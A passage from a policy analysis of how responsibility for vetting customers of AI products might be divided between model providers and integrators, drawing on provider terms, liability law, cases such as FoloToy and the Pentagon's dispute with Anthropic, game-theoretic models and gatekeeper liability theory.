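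The current policies, in force since 20 November 2026, again require OpenAI's prior review and approval, but only for firms that run a service through which others directly access its models. Using a model to power a feature in an application does not by itself require approval, so the code-security firm can sign up without it.

The firm must accept OpenAI's terms. The May 2025 version of the services agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through the customer's own application. The customer may offer its application to others, but may not resell access to its account or trade in API keys. OpenAI (2026) kept these rules in a version that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April.

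Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies directly to the end users of products that integrate its model Claude. It also sets rules for how integrators build those products. A consumer chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. If a product recommends whom to hire, what dose to take or whether to grant a loan, a qualified person must normally review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved.

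The table compares these terms with Google's for its Gemini models and with Meta's licence for Llama, a family of open-weight models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Meta (Llama licence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbid** | Listed harmful uses, including breaking into others' systems | Listed harmful uses, including looking for flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation | Listed harmful uses; any product aimed at minors | Listed harmful uses |
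| **Disclose** | AI-generated speech, for one voice feature | That a chatbot is an AI; AI's part in high-risk advice and decisions | May not pass off output as human work in order to deceive | Known dangers of the system |
| **Monitor** | No general duty, but the integrator answers for its users | Human review of high-risk advice and decisions; responsibility for the conduct of its agents | No general duty | No general duty |
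| **Pass on** | Must not let end users break the policies | The policy binds end users directly | Must require end users to follow the law and the terms | A copy of the licence |
| **Resell** | No accounts or keys; direct model access only with approval | Only through authorised channels | No sublicensing of the API | Allowed, under the licence |
| **Sanction** | Suspension, termination, indemnity | Warning, throttling, suspension, termination, indemnity | Suspension or termination | Loss of the licence, indemnity |

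None of the four companies has a general rule requiring integrators to find out who their customers are. But an integrator that knows nothing about its users can't be sure it is obeying some of the companies' other rules. Anthropic forbids integrators to give access to anyone it has banned or anyone in a region it does not support. OpenAI's business terms, which the tracking site ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 as *OpenAI Business Terms*, make the integrator, as OpenAI's customer, solely responsible for complying with sanctions and export controls.

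The most attractive feature of the contractual approach is that the provider demands a result and leaves the method to the integrator. A firm that sells to twelve hospitals and has visited all of them can rely on what it already knows, while a firm that takes anonymous subscriptions online may need to see documents. It would be hard to write a statute that flexible. But Anthropic publishes no list of the people it has banned, so an integrator can break the rule against serving them without any way of knowing.

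An integrator that offers several models has to satisfy several providers at once. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from Anthropic and several other developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the others on less than 60% of those 127 restrictions. Klyman found little evidence that firms distributing other companies' models had built tools to enforce each developer's rules. But he expected companies to comply more readily than individuals, because companies have lawyers who worry about risk.

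Contracts are least effective for open-weight models, whose developers usually can't see how people use them. Klyman adds that it is unclear whether copyright protects models, and so whether developers can enforce licences that depend on it. Even if they can, licensees may have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the people they pass the model on to. Some developers impose no restrictions on use, so integrators that build on their models have no contractual duty to them to limit uses. Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model under a standard open-source licence with no such restrictions.

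### Who pays under the contract

Integrators notice suspension before any other sanction. The terms also set out who pays if an outsider sues, and they largely favour the provider.

OpenAI's services agreement requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application. In return, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer API customers much narrower protection. They cover claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer or its users ignored or disabled relevant safety features. Anthropic's terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, also make customers pay for claims that arise when their users break the usage policy.

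Suppose the code-security firm pays OpenAI $200,000 a year, and someone uses the assistant to break into a hospital. If the hospital sues OpenAI over the firm's product, the agreement requires the firm to cover OpenAI's losses without limit. The firm's own claims against OpenAI are normally limited to what it paid in the previous twelve months, which here is $200,000.

An integrator with that much at stake has good reason to choose its customers carefully, which is how the contractual approach should work. But a small firm can't pay more than it owns. A firm worth $2 million has no more reason to worry about the hospital losing $30 million than $3 million, since liability for either would ruin it. BSA observes that many integrators are small, which is a fair argument against giving them costly duties, but also an argument against relying on liability to control them. Insurance could solve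 part of this problem, particularly if insurers refused to cover firms that made no checks, although insurers would then be imposing the vetting duty that the legislature had declined to create.

### What courts can do without a vetting statute

Negligence is the most general route. The victim must show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. Courts in common-law countries are reluctant to hold a seller liable for someone else's deliberate crime, but they make exceptions, notably when the seller supplies something dangerous to a person it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it.

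That exception gives an integrator a reason to pay attention to warning signs, but also a reason not to look for them. If the code-security firm reviews its subscribers' activity and overlooks something suspicious, a victim can argue that the firm had reason to know. A firm that never reviewed anything is legally safer, unless a court decides that failing to look was careless.

A court can decide what reasonable care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, tugboat owners lost barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owners liable because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A judge could likewise find integrators negligent for never checking their customers, even if few integrators do. That would create a vetting duty without legislation, but only after someone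 had been harmed and had sued.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, victims do not have to prove carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on the seller's servers. A person harmed by a defective AI product can claim against the integrator as its manufacturer, and against the model provider if the model was a defective component. Neither company can use a contract to avoid liability to the victim. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

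Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If a state misses the deadline, victims will generally have to rely on its older rules until it complies, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. The European Commission has dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases about AI.

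The new rules fit the hospital break-in poorly. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital could not. The patient would still have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An assistant that finds security flaws when asked to is arguably working as designed. The directive will therefore help people more when an AI product malfunctions than when a criminal uses a working one to harm them.

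The best-known court cases on AI products have not settled whether suppliers are liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, which had deployed the chatbot, to pay him about C$812 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should bear any of the cost, because the passenger had not sued the supplier.

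In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of hiring software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley said that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join a claim of age discrimination. The rulings show that a firm that sells to businesses can still be sued by the people those businesses affect, though neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

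*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to settling how liability is divided between the maker of a product and the maker of the technology inside it. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversation with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims against the chatbot's maker over the product's design and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether a component's maker is liable.

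These claimants all alleged harm from a product that was being used more or less as intended, and none was the victim of a customer that the seller should have turned away. The cases therefore have little bearing on vetting, though they do give integrators a reason to test their products. The airline case didn't give the airline's supplier even that reason.

### FoloToy

The toymaker FoloToy had agreed to OpenAI's rules like any other integrator. OpenAI suspended the company in November 2025, within days of U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), citing its ban on using its services to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18.

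OpenAI has told reporters that it runs classifiers to help protect minors, but it has not said that they flagged the Kumma teddy bear before PIRG's testers did. FoloToy evidently either missed the problem or did not act on it.

Once OpenAI knew of the problem, its contract let it cut off FoloToy, a firm in another country, without a court order and probably faster than any regulator would have acted. FoloToy withdrew its toys and announced a safety audit. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the toys were back on sale about a week later. According to AFP, FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. If so, the cutoff removed OpenAI's model from the toy but did not keep the toy off the market.

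When sales resumed, FoloToy's customer portal listed OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options, and the company was still advertising them in March 2026. But Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Either the advertising was false or FoloToy was getting the models in some way OpenAI had not found, and a parent choosing a toy could not tell which.

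OpenAI's contract also didn't cover other companies' models, so its suspension did not address all of the dangerous advice. Kumma let its owner choose among models, and some of that advice, including how to light matches, came in tests with a model from the French company Mistral.

The problem extends beyond FoloToy. PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use it in products for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reported more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading models. When reporters asked OpenAI about another toymaker, Alilo, in December 2025, a spokesperson said OpenAI had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API activity from its domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.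 A provider can't hold a firm to a contract if it doesn't know whether the firm is using its model. OpenAI's new approval rule for services that pass on direct access may help, since a toymaker could use such a service to get a model without dealing with OpenAI.

Park (2026), in *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, a letter from PIRG's president, concludes that AI companies should not be able to outsource child safety to third parties that nobody knows anything about. OpenAI says every developer must follow its rules, and in March 2026 it published ready-made safety policies to help developers do so for teenagers, covering subjects including graphic content, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens*, 2026). Each may be right about part of the problem. The policies would probably help a small toymaker that wants to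 follow the rules, but they do not identify careless developers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second case has a much more powerful customer. In November 2024, Anthropic and the integrator, Palantir, which builds data software for governments, announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's platform. Anthropic wanted to keep barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove these two limits (ConductAtlas, *Change record*, 2026).

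It is unclear whether anyone detected a breach. That February, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A US official told reporters that Anthropic had asked Palantir about it. Anthropic said that it had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, and that its talks with partners had covered only routine technical matters. Whichever account is right, a provider can see little on its own of what people do with its model on a classified network, and would depend on the integrator or the customer to tell it. No public record shows that Palantir checked its customer's uses against Anthropic's limits, and it would have had little to gain by checking.

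The contract held in the sense that Anthropic kept its limits, but the only party sanctioned was Anthropic, which had insisted on them. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Providers need some such ability to enforce any limit on use after the sale.

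In BSA's favor, a vetting duty would not have prevented this dispute. Everyone knew who the customer was but disagreed about what it should be allowed to do. Both providers now expect to settle such questions by negotiation. Anthropic's policy lets it tailor restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses. Contracts can adapt to a customer like the Pentagon far better than a general rule could. But bargaining power partly determines their terms, and an integrator that depends on one large customer will seldom refuse that customer's terms.

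### The claim that has to be true

Contracts and liability both take effect after harm is done. An integrator will be careful about its customers if it expects to lose access to its model or lose money when one of them does harm, and it will expect that only if such harm is usually discovered.

This is plausible for a toy, because anyone can buy one, ask it about matches and publish the answer. Outsiders can't inspect the code-security firm's customers that way. The hospital would know that someone had broken in, but probably not that an AI assistant had found the way in, let alone whose assistant it was or which reseller had supplied it. The case for leaving vetting to contracts and courts therefore depends on whether outsiders, victims or providers detect misuse through integrators' products, and trace it to the firm that sold the access, often enough for that firm to fear the consequences.

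## The case for placing the duty on the model provider, alone or with the integrator

If outsiders seldom trace misuse to the integrator that sold the access, lawmakers could place the duty to vet on the model provider, whose servers handle the requests. There are far fewer providers than integrators, and providers have more money and more specialists. They can also stop a request before anyone acts on the answer. One version of this view gives providers the whole duty. The other gives integrators a duty too, because either firm may do less if the law binds only the other.

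### Why start with providers

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in detail for regulating providers first. They are concerned with firms that modify another company's model. Modification can weaken the model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, and so defeat rules that bind only the provider. Legislators could regulate the modifying firms directly, require providers to limit the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They could also combine these options.

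Direct regulation would let an authority act against a firm that has made a model dangerous, without waiting for the provider. But it would have to cover a great many firms. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows customers to modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, the authority might be unable to monitor them all, and a firm that reaches a model only through an API may not be able to tell how its changes have damaged the model. Williams and colleagues expect guidance and lawsuits to be too weak by themselves, since victims would struggle to prove carelessness and courts are slow to develop new doctrine.

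That leaves the providers. Many say they already monitor customers and restrict modification, and a law would make those practices compulsory. The table takes four of the tools that Williams and colleagues list and adds how far each would help with a firm that only calls a model without modifying it.

| Tool | What the provider might have to do | Use with a firm that only calls the model |
|---|---|---|
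| Vetting | Check a firm before letting it modify the model, and refuse one that has broken the rules before | Works if the check comes before API access |
| Limits on modification | Block fine-tuning above a set amount of computing power, or make extra checks | None |
| Monitoring | Look for training on, say, data about chemical or biological weapons, and withdraw access | Works if the provider looks at requests instead of training data |
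| Safety margins | Show that the model would stay safe after likely modifications | Some, if the margin allows for users whom nobody has checked |

Some of these tools are weaker than they look. The paper's example of a limit on modification is 10% of the computing power used in the original training, yet the same paper reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%. A 10% cap would therefore stop hardly any of the changes it is meant to prevent. Refusing firms with a bad record would require a central register, as the paper acknowledges, because otherwise a firm that one provider has banned can apply to another.

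They also list drawbacks to regulating providers. The authority could not act directly against the firm that caused the harm. Providers might forbid harmless modifications to protect themselves, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring use. Many of the tools are impractical for open-weight models.

Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate firms that modify models only if harm from modified models continued despite the rules on providers. A firm would then acquire duties when it modified a regulated model and either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had other reason to think the risk unacceptable. It would have to register with an authority, describe its changes and intended use of the model, and show that it had kept the risk acceptable. Williams and colleagues concede that verified cases of harm from such firms are surprisingly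 scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. This scarcity is a reason to try rules on providers alone first, but also to doubt how much harm any of these rules would prevent.

### Firms that only call a model

The paper excludes firms that use a model unmodified, as many integrators do, so the argument needs extending to cover them. It is not always clear which firms these are, because the paper counts scaffolding as a modification. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting a job into steps or letting the model act as an agent. The code-security firm may well have built some, while a shop's refund chatbot probably has very little.

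The argument for starting with the provider is stronger when a firm sells the model unmodified. The provider's safety tests still apply to the model being sold, and every request reaches the provider's servers. Such firms probably also outnumber those that modify models, so regulating each of them would be even harder.

The reserve rule, however, no longer fits, because it applies only when safeguards are altered, and an integrator of this kind adds risk through the people it lets in. If the code-security firm accepts anyone with a credit card but leaves the provider's safeguards as they were, it never triggers the duty. A version for vetting would need a different trigger, which might be concealment. A firm would then take on duties of its own if it, or the resellers it sold through, gave the provider no way to tell users apart.

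Other industries offer precedents, some of which the paper's appendix describes. Williams and colleagues explain that EU rules on chemicals that can be made into explosives require a supplier to verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious transactions. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied it and whom it supplied. The food rule would suit the reseller problem because each firm would have to know only its own suppliers and buyers. After a break-in, investigators could follow the records from one firm to the next to help find the intruder, but the rule would do little to prevent break-ins.

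### How a rule for integrators alone can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, give a reason to regulate the provider even when the integrator is the obvious firm to regulate. In their game-theoretic model, the provider first sets the technology's level of safety, which the integrator can then raise but not lower. A safer product earns more revenue, which the firms share. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount.

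In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in. If the provider adds *p* units of safety and the integrator adds *q*, then

- the provider's payoff is δ*r*(*p* + *q*) − *c*₀*p*²
- the integrator's payoff is (1 − δ)*r*(*p* + *q*) − *c*₁*q*²

where *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how costly safety is for each firm. Without regulation, the provider does best by adding δ*r*/2*c*₀ and the integrator by adding (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁.

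Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the firms split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. Each firm then receives 1 for every unit of safety, whichever firm added it. Each adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each firm makes a profit of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach 1.8, below the 2 that the firms already reach, and holds only the integrator responsible. The provider moves first and knows that the integrator will have to make up any shortfall. If the provider adds 1 unit as before, it makes 1.5. If it adds nothing, the integrator must supply all 1.8 units, and the provider collects 1.8 without spending anything. The integrator also receives 1.8 but pays 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62, for a profit of 0.18. It would earn zero by leaving the market, so it stays, and the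 rule lowers safety from 2 to 1.8.

The same thing happens at any floor between 1.5 and 2, and a floor just above 1.5 cuts the product's safety by a quarter. A floor above 2 raises safety but leaves the integrator worse off. At 2.5, the provider adds only about 0.26, just enough to keep the integrator from quitting, and the integrator earns nothing.

If the regulator keeps the 1.8 floor and also requires the provider to add at least 1 unit, the integrator again adds 1 and safety returns to 2. This works only if the provider's floor is high enough. With a floor of 0.5, the provider would add exactly 0.5, earn about 1.68, and leave the integrator to raise safety to 1.8.

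| Rule | Provider adds | Integrator adds | Safety of the product | Provider makes | Integrator makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Product at least 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
| Provider at least 1, product at least 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Provider at least 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Provider at least 2, product at least 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

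The last row is the best argument for binding both firms. Safety doubles, and each firm makes more than it did without any rule. Promises alone would not achieve this. If the provider added 2 units on trust, the integrator would do best to add only 1, and would then make 2.5 while the provider made 1. The provider can foresee this, so it does not add the second unit. Floors on both firms let each invest knowing that the other must too. A floor on the provider alone also raises safety, and in this game it never backfires, but it raises safety less than floors on both firms do, and the provider bears the cost.

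The example holds the split of revenue fixed, but in the paper the firms bargain over it after they know the rules and before either invests. Bargaining reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In one case from Laufer and colleagues, with revenue and both cost coefficients set to 1, a floor of 0.49 on the integrator raises the provider's share from 50% to about 88%, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

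A later version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety. It proves that every such game has some weak floor that backfires, provided that the firms would invest in both without regulation and that improving one doesn't make the other too much more expensive. In simulations of 49,686 games with bargaining, however, the harmful floors occupied a narrow range and did modest damage, and floors that left both firms better off were more common.

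### What the game leaves out

Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as existence results and caution against reading them as direct policy prescriptions. They have no data on AI rules because there has been little regulation to observe. Their closest real case is Amazon's use of delivery contractors. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving firms whose schedules and finances Amazon influenced, and Amazon answered that the contractors were responsible. This is what we would expect if a company left its safety duties to its contractors, but showing that a legal rule made Amazon less careful would require comparing its conduct before and after the rule.

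The game also treats safety as a single total, in which a unit from the integrator fully replaces a unit from the provider. Laufer himself gives a reason to doubt this in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. He writes that a firm building software to summarise doctors' notes can test it on clinical cases, but cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the model. If the integrator can't do the provider's part however much it spends, the outcome depends on whether the regulator can detect that the part is missing. If so, the regulator would keep the product off the market, and the provider would lose its revenue and so have a reason to do the work. Otherwise, the regulator would approve a product that is less safe than its paperwork suggests.

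In the game, the integrator either meets the floor or leaves the market. A real integrator could also pretend to comply. In the example, if the provider adds nothing, an integrator that ignores the 1.8 floor and adds only 1 unit would make 0.5 instead of 0.18, and the product would be half as safe as with no rule. A provider that expected this would go back to adding its own unit. The worst case is therefore that the provider relies on a rule nobody enforces, which is a real possibility when a law covers thousands of small firms.

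Most of the analysis also covers only one provider and one integrator. Laufer and colleagues think competition among providers might reduce the backfiring, since integrators could choose a provider that had done more on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider serving several rival firms, uses different assumptions about costs and fees, and finds no backfiring. In that model, a minimum safety requirement raises investment whether it applies to the provider or to the firms downstream.

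Tsoy's result still gives some support to regulating providers. The rival firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its work creates. But very strict rules might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. It leaves out catastrophic risks and doesn't fit a case like a break-in at a hospital.

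### Two checks on the same customer

None of these models includes a malicious customer. Laufer and colleagues count misuse among the harms that safety spending reduces, but the customers in their model never react to that spending. A real malicious customer reacts by trying another seller when one refuses him, and he may lie to both.

Vetting also differs from the game in how the two parties' efforts combine. In the game, the integrator can make up for a provider that does nothing by doing more of the same work. But an identity check at sign-up and a classifier that reads requests detect different things, so doing one twice as well does not replace the other. If either is enough to stop a bad customer, a better comparison is the model of shared protection in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), a paper on game theory. In that model, two parties each choose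 how likely their own safeguard is to work, the safeguards are independent, and both parties are protected if either safeguard works.

Suppose the provider and the integrator would each catch half of bad customers if it were the only one checking. Knowing that the other checks too, each catches only a third, and together they catch about 56%. If the law then requires the integrator to catch half, the provider cuts back to a quarter, and together they catch 62.5%. If the law requires both to catch half, they catch 75%. So the provider's free-riding reduces the benefit of a duty on the integrator, but the public is still no worse off than it would be with no duty at all.

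That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the numbers and on both firms caring equally about catching misuse. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding people to check the same thing can make a system less reliable, because each relies on the others. A provider that would lose nothing from a break-in through the code-security firm's product might rely very heavily on that firm's checks.

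Other parts of vetting work only if both firms do their share. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* contrasts systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort with "weakest link" systems, in which it depends on whoever makes the least effort. Blocking a user is close to the weakest-link case, because the provider's block achieves little if the integrator lets the same person sign up again. A duty on the integrator therefore makes the provider's work more valuable, and the provider has less reason to cut back.

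The market as a whole has the same weakness, because an intruder turned away by nine sellers of code-security assistants can still buy from a tenth that does not vet its customers. A provider that supplies all ten can set one minimum vetting standard for them and can notice the same attack arriving through several products. This seems a better reason than the backfiring result to place the vetting duty on the provider. It also has a limit, since the tenth seller could switch to a less demanding provider or to an open-weight model.

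The case for giving both firms duties therefore also applies to vetting, but for somewhat different reasons. Each firm can do something that the other can't, and a firm that faces no consequences has little reason to do its part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the economics of accident law the general principle that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that shields one of them from consequences encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. The principle applies to an exempt provider as much as to an exempt integrator.

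### Can a provider judge what it sees?

Critics of provider duties reply that the provider is too far removed from customers to vet them. Reed and colleagues observe that users in regulated sectors are typically firms with their own compliance obligations, such as banks. An intruder's request can also look just like one from a contractor whom a hospital pays to test its software, so a provider that is liable for the intruder and earns very little from the contractor will be inclined to refuse both.

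A provider that cannot perform a legally required check may withdraw its models from everyone. In June 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models for all users. The order was sudden, and a provider with a year to prepare might have found a better way to comply. But it would still have to get information about an integrator's users from the integrator, or make those users identify themselves to both companies.

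Laufer argues that policymakers should ask what each firm needs to contribute, and that searching for the single best-placed firm is a mistake. For vetting, the law could require the provider to find out from the integrator what the product is for, who may buy it and what ordinary use looks like. The provider would then be responsible for acting when requests didn't fit that description. The code-security firm, for example, could tell its provider that subscribers may submit only code they own or have permission to test, and that the firm checks this at sign-up. That would give the provider grounds to question a user who stopped asking for repairs and started asking about a live system elsewhere.

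This is a good answer if the provider and integrator share the duty, but a poor one if the provider bears it alone. The provider would be relying on what the integrator told it, and an integrator with no duty could supply a convenient description without checking anything. A provider could reasonably take sole responsibility for monitoring requests, but not for knowing who is making them.

Both versions depend on providers being able to identify dangerous users in traffic that reaches them under an integrator's name, often enough to matter and without cutting off many honest ones. If providers can do this, placing the duty on a small number of companies would protect the public from misuse through thousands of products. Otherwise, the duty would produce refusals and paperwork, and effective vetting would have to happen where the customer signs up.

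## The case for making integrators check customers as banks do

Customers sign up with the integrator, so it has the first chance to find out who they are. Banks have the same chance when someone opens an account, and the law requires them to check customers' identities. Lawmakers could require the same of integrators. Legal scholars developed the theory behind such duties decades ago with accountants and employers in mind, and policy researchers have since applied it to firms that rent out computing power.

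### Why lawmakers enlist gatekeepers

States mostly deter crime by punishing criminals. In the economist Gary Becker's account, which Huang summarises in a study of gatekeeper liability, a rational offender compares his expected gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction. If an intruder expects to make $50,000 from a break-in and has a 1% chance of conviction, only a fine above $5 million would deter him, which is probably more than he could pay. Prison deters some people who can't pay, but it costs the state money, and if minor crimes carry very long sentences, offenders have little reason not to commit worse ones. The state can try to catch more offenders instead, but this is expensive, especially when they work from other countries.

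Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined another option, imposing liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant who had no part in a company's fraud can make it harder to sell the company's shares by refusing to approve false accounts.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes several roles that gatekeepers can play. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A chaperone uses a continuing relationship with a client to watch and influence what the client does. A whistleblower tells the authorities. Banks do all of these jobs, and a duty modelled on banking would require an integrator to screen customers at sign-up, watch and influence their conduct afterwards, and report them to the authorities when that conduct looked criminal.

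### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman thought that firms able to help should have to do so only under four conditions, which Zittrain quotes. Integrators meet some of these conditions much better than others.

A duty to check customers is justified only if the misconduct is serious and the penalties a state can realistically impose fail to deter it. Break-ins at hospitals meet both conditions, but most misuse of AI products doesn't. This is a reason to confine any duty to products that can help with serious crimes, and to exempt the makers of products such as refund chatbots.

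The gatekeeper must also have too little incentive of its own to act. This is probably true of the code-security firm, which has little reason to fear suspension or lawsuits if victims seldom trace break-ins to its assistant.

Integrators have the most trouble meeting the next condition, which is that gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else is on the market. An intruder whom the firm refuses may find another seller or use an open-weight model. Requiring every seller to check customers would make it harder to find another seller, as far as regulators enforced the duty, but it wouldn't stop intruders from using open-weight models. Checks might still help if the firm's product were much better than the alternatives, or if less determined intruders gave up.

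Even a gatekeeper that can prevent misconduct may be unwilling to, because its clients pay it. Huang recounts that after the energy company Enron collapsed, the legal scholar John Coffee argued that this conflict of interest explained why gatekeeper liability had failed. The close relationship that lets an auditor watch a client also gives the auditor a reason not to offend that client. An integrator that gets a third of its revenue from one reseller would have a similar conflict of interest.

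Finally, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Whether they can depends on what the gatekeeper has to check. Looking up a company in a public register takes minutes, but deciding whether a customer owns the code it submitted may require an expert, who could still be wrong.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, and Huang describes how competition can increase it. If one bank checks a little more strictly than its rival, wrongdoers move to the rival, which must then become stricter too. Both end up checking more than is good for society, or leave risky markets, as some banks have left Caribbean countries. Integrators could likewise check too strictly, or turn away customers who look risky and bring in little money.

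The legal scholar Andrew Tuch doubts that lawmakers can often justify gatekeeper liability. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he writes that it only supplements the liability of wrongdoers and their companies, so its supporters must show that the combination deters more cheaply than the alternatives. He considers this difficult if not impossible, at least when the policymakers they must convince are wary of new liability. Supporters of a duty on integrators haven't shown it. They would need to know how much serious misuse passes through integrators' products, and Williams and colleagues found few verified cases even among firms that modify models.

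### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a related principle, that liability for accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whether or not that party was at fault. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to minimise the combined cost of accidents, efforts to avoid them, spreading losses and administering the system.

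Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost depends on the vetting task. For identifying a direct customer, it is usually the integrator, because the customer already gives it a name and a means of payment, while a provider would have to put the same customer through a second sign-up. For identifying a reseller's buyers, it is the reseller. The provider is best placed to notice a single attack that arrives through ten products. Sometimes the hospital that was attacked could have prevented the break-in for less than any of them by installing an update.

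Calabresi's principle thus supports making integrators check customers' identities, and probably supports making them ask about purpose, but it does not support giving them all of the vetting. Administrative costs weigh against even these duties, because a regulator would have to supervise a great many small firms. Liability also need not fall on one party. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) found in *Sharing Residual Liability* that dividing a loss between the injurer and the victim may be optimal, although they did not study two firms in a supply chain.

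### Egan and Heim's plan for computing power

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) then set out a detailed plan, proposing that the US government require cloud companies to check any customer that rents enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

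The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, initially about as many as developers used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The government would review it regularly, and might lower it if training became more efficient or raise it if society became better at managing the risks. Cloud companies would not need to look at customers' data to apply the threshold, because they already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations.

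A customer would go through these steps:

1. The cloud company keeps a running total of the customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
2. Before reaching the threshold, the customer supplies its incorporation papers, directors' names and tax number. It also gives the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. The test for a beneficial owner is substantial control of the company or a stake of at least 25%.
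3. The cloud company checks these details against government registries. It also asks what the computing power is for, in general terms, and who else will use it if the customer sublets.
4. It then watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as a pattern that suggests training when the customer had said it would only run a finished model.
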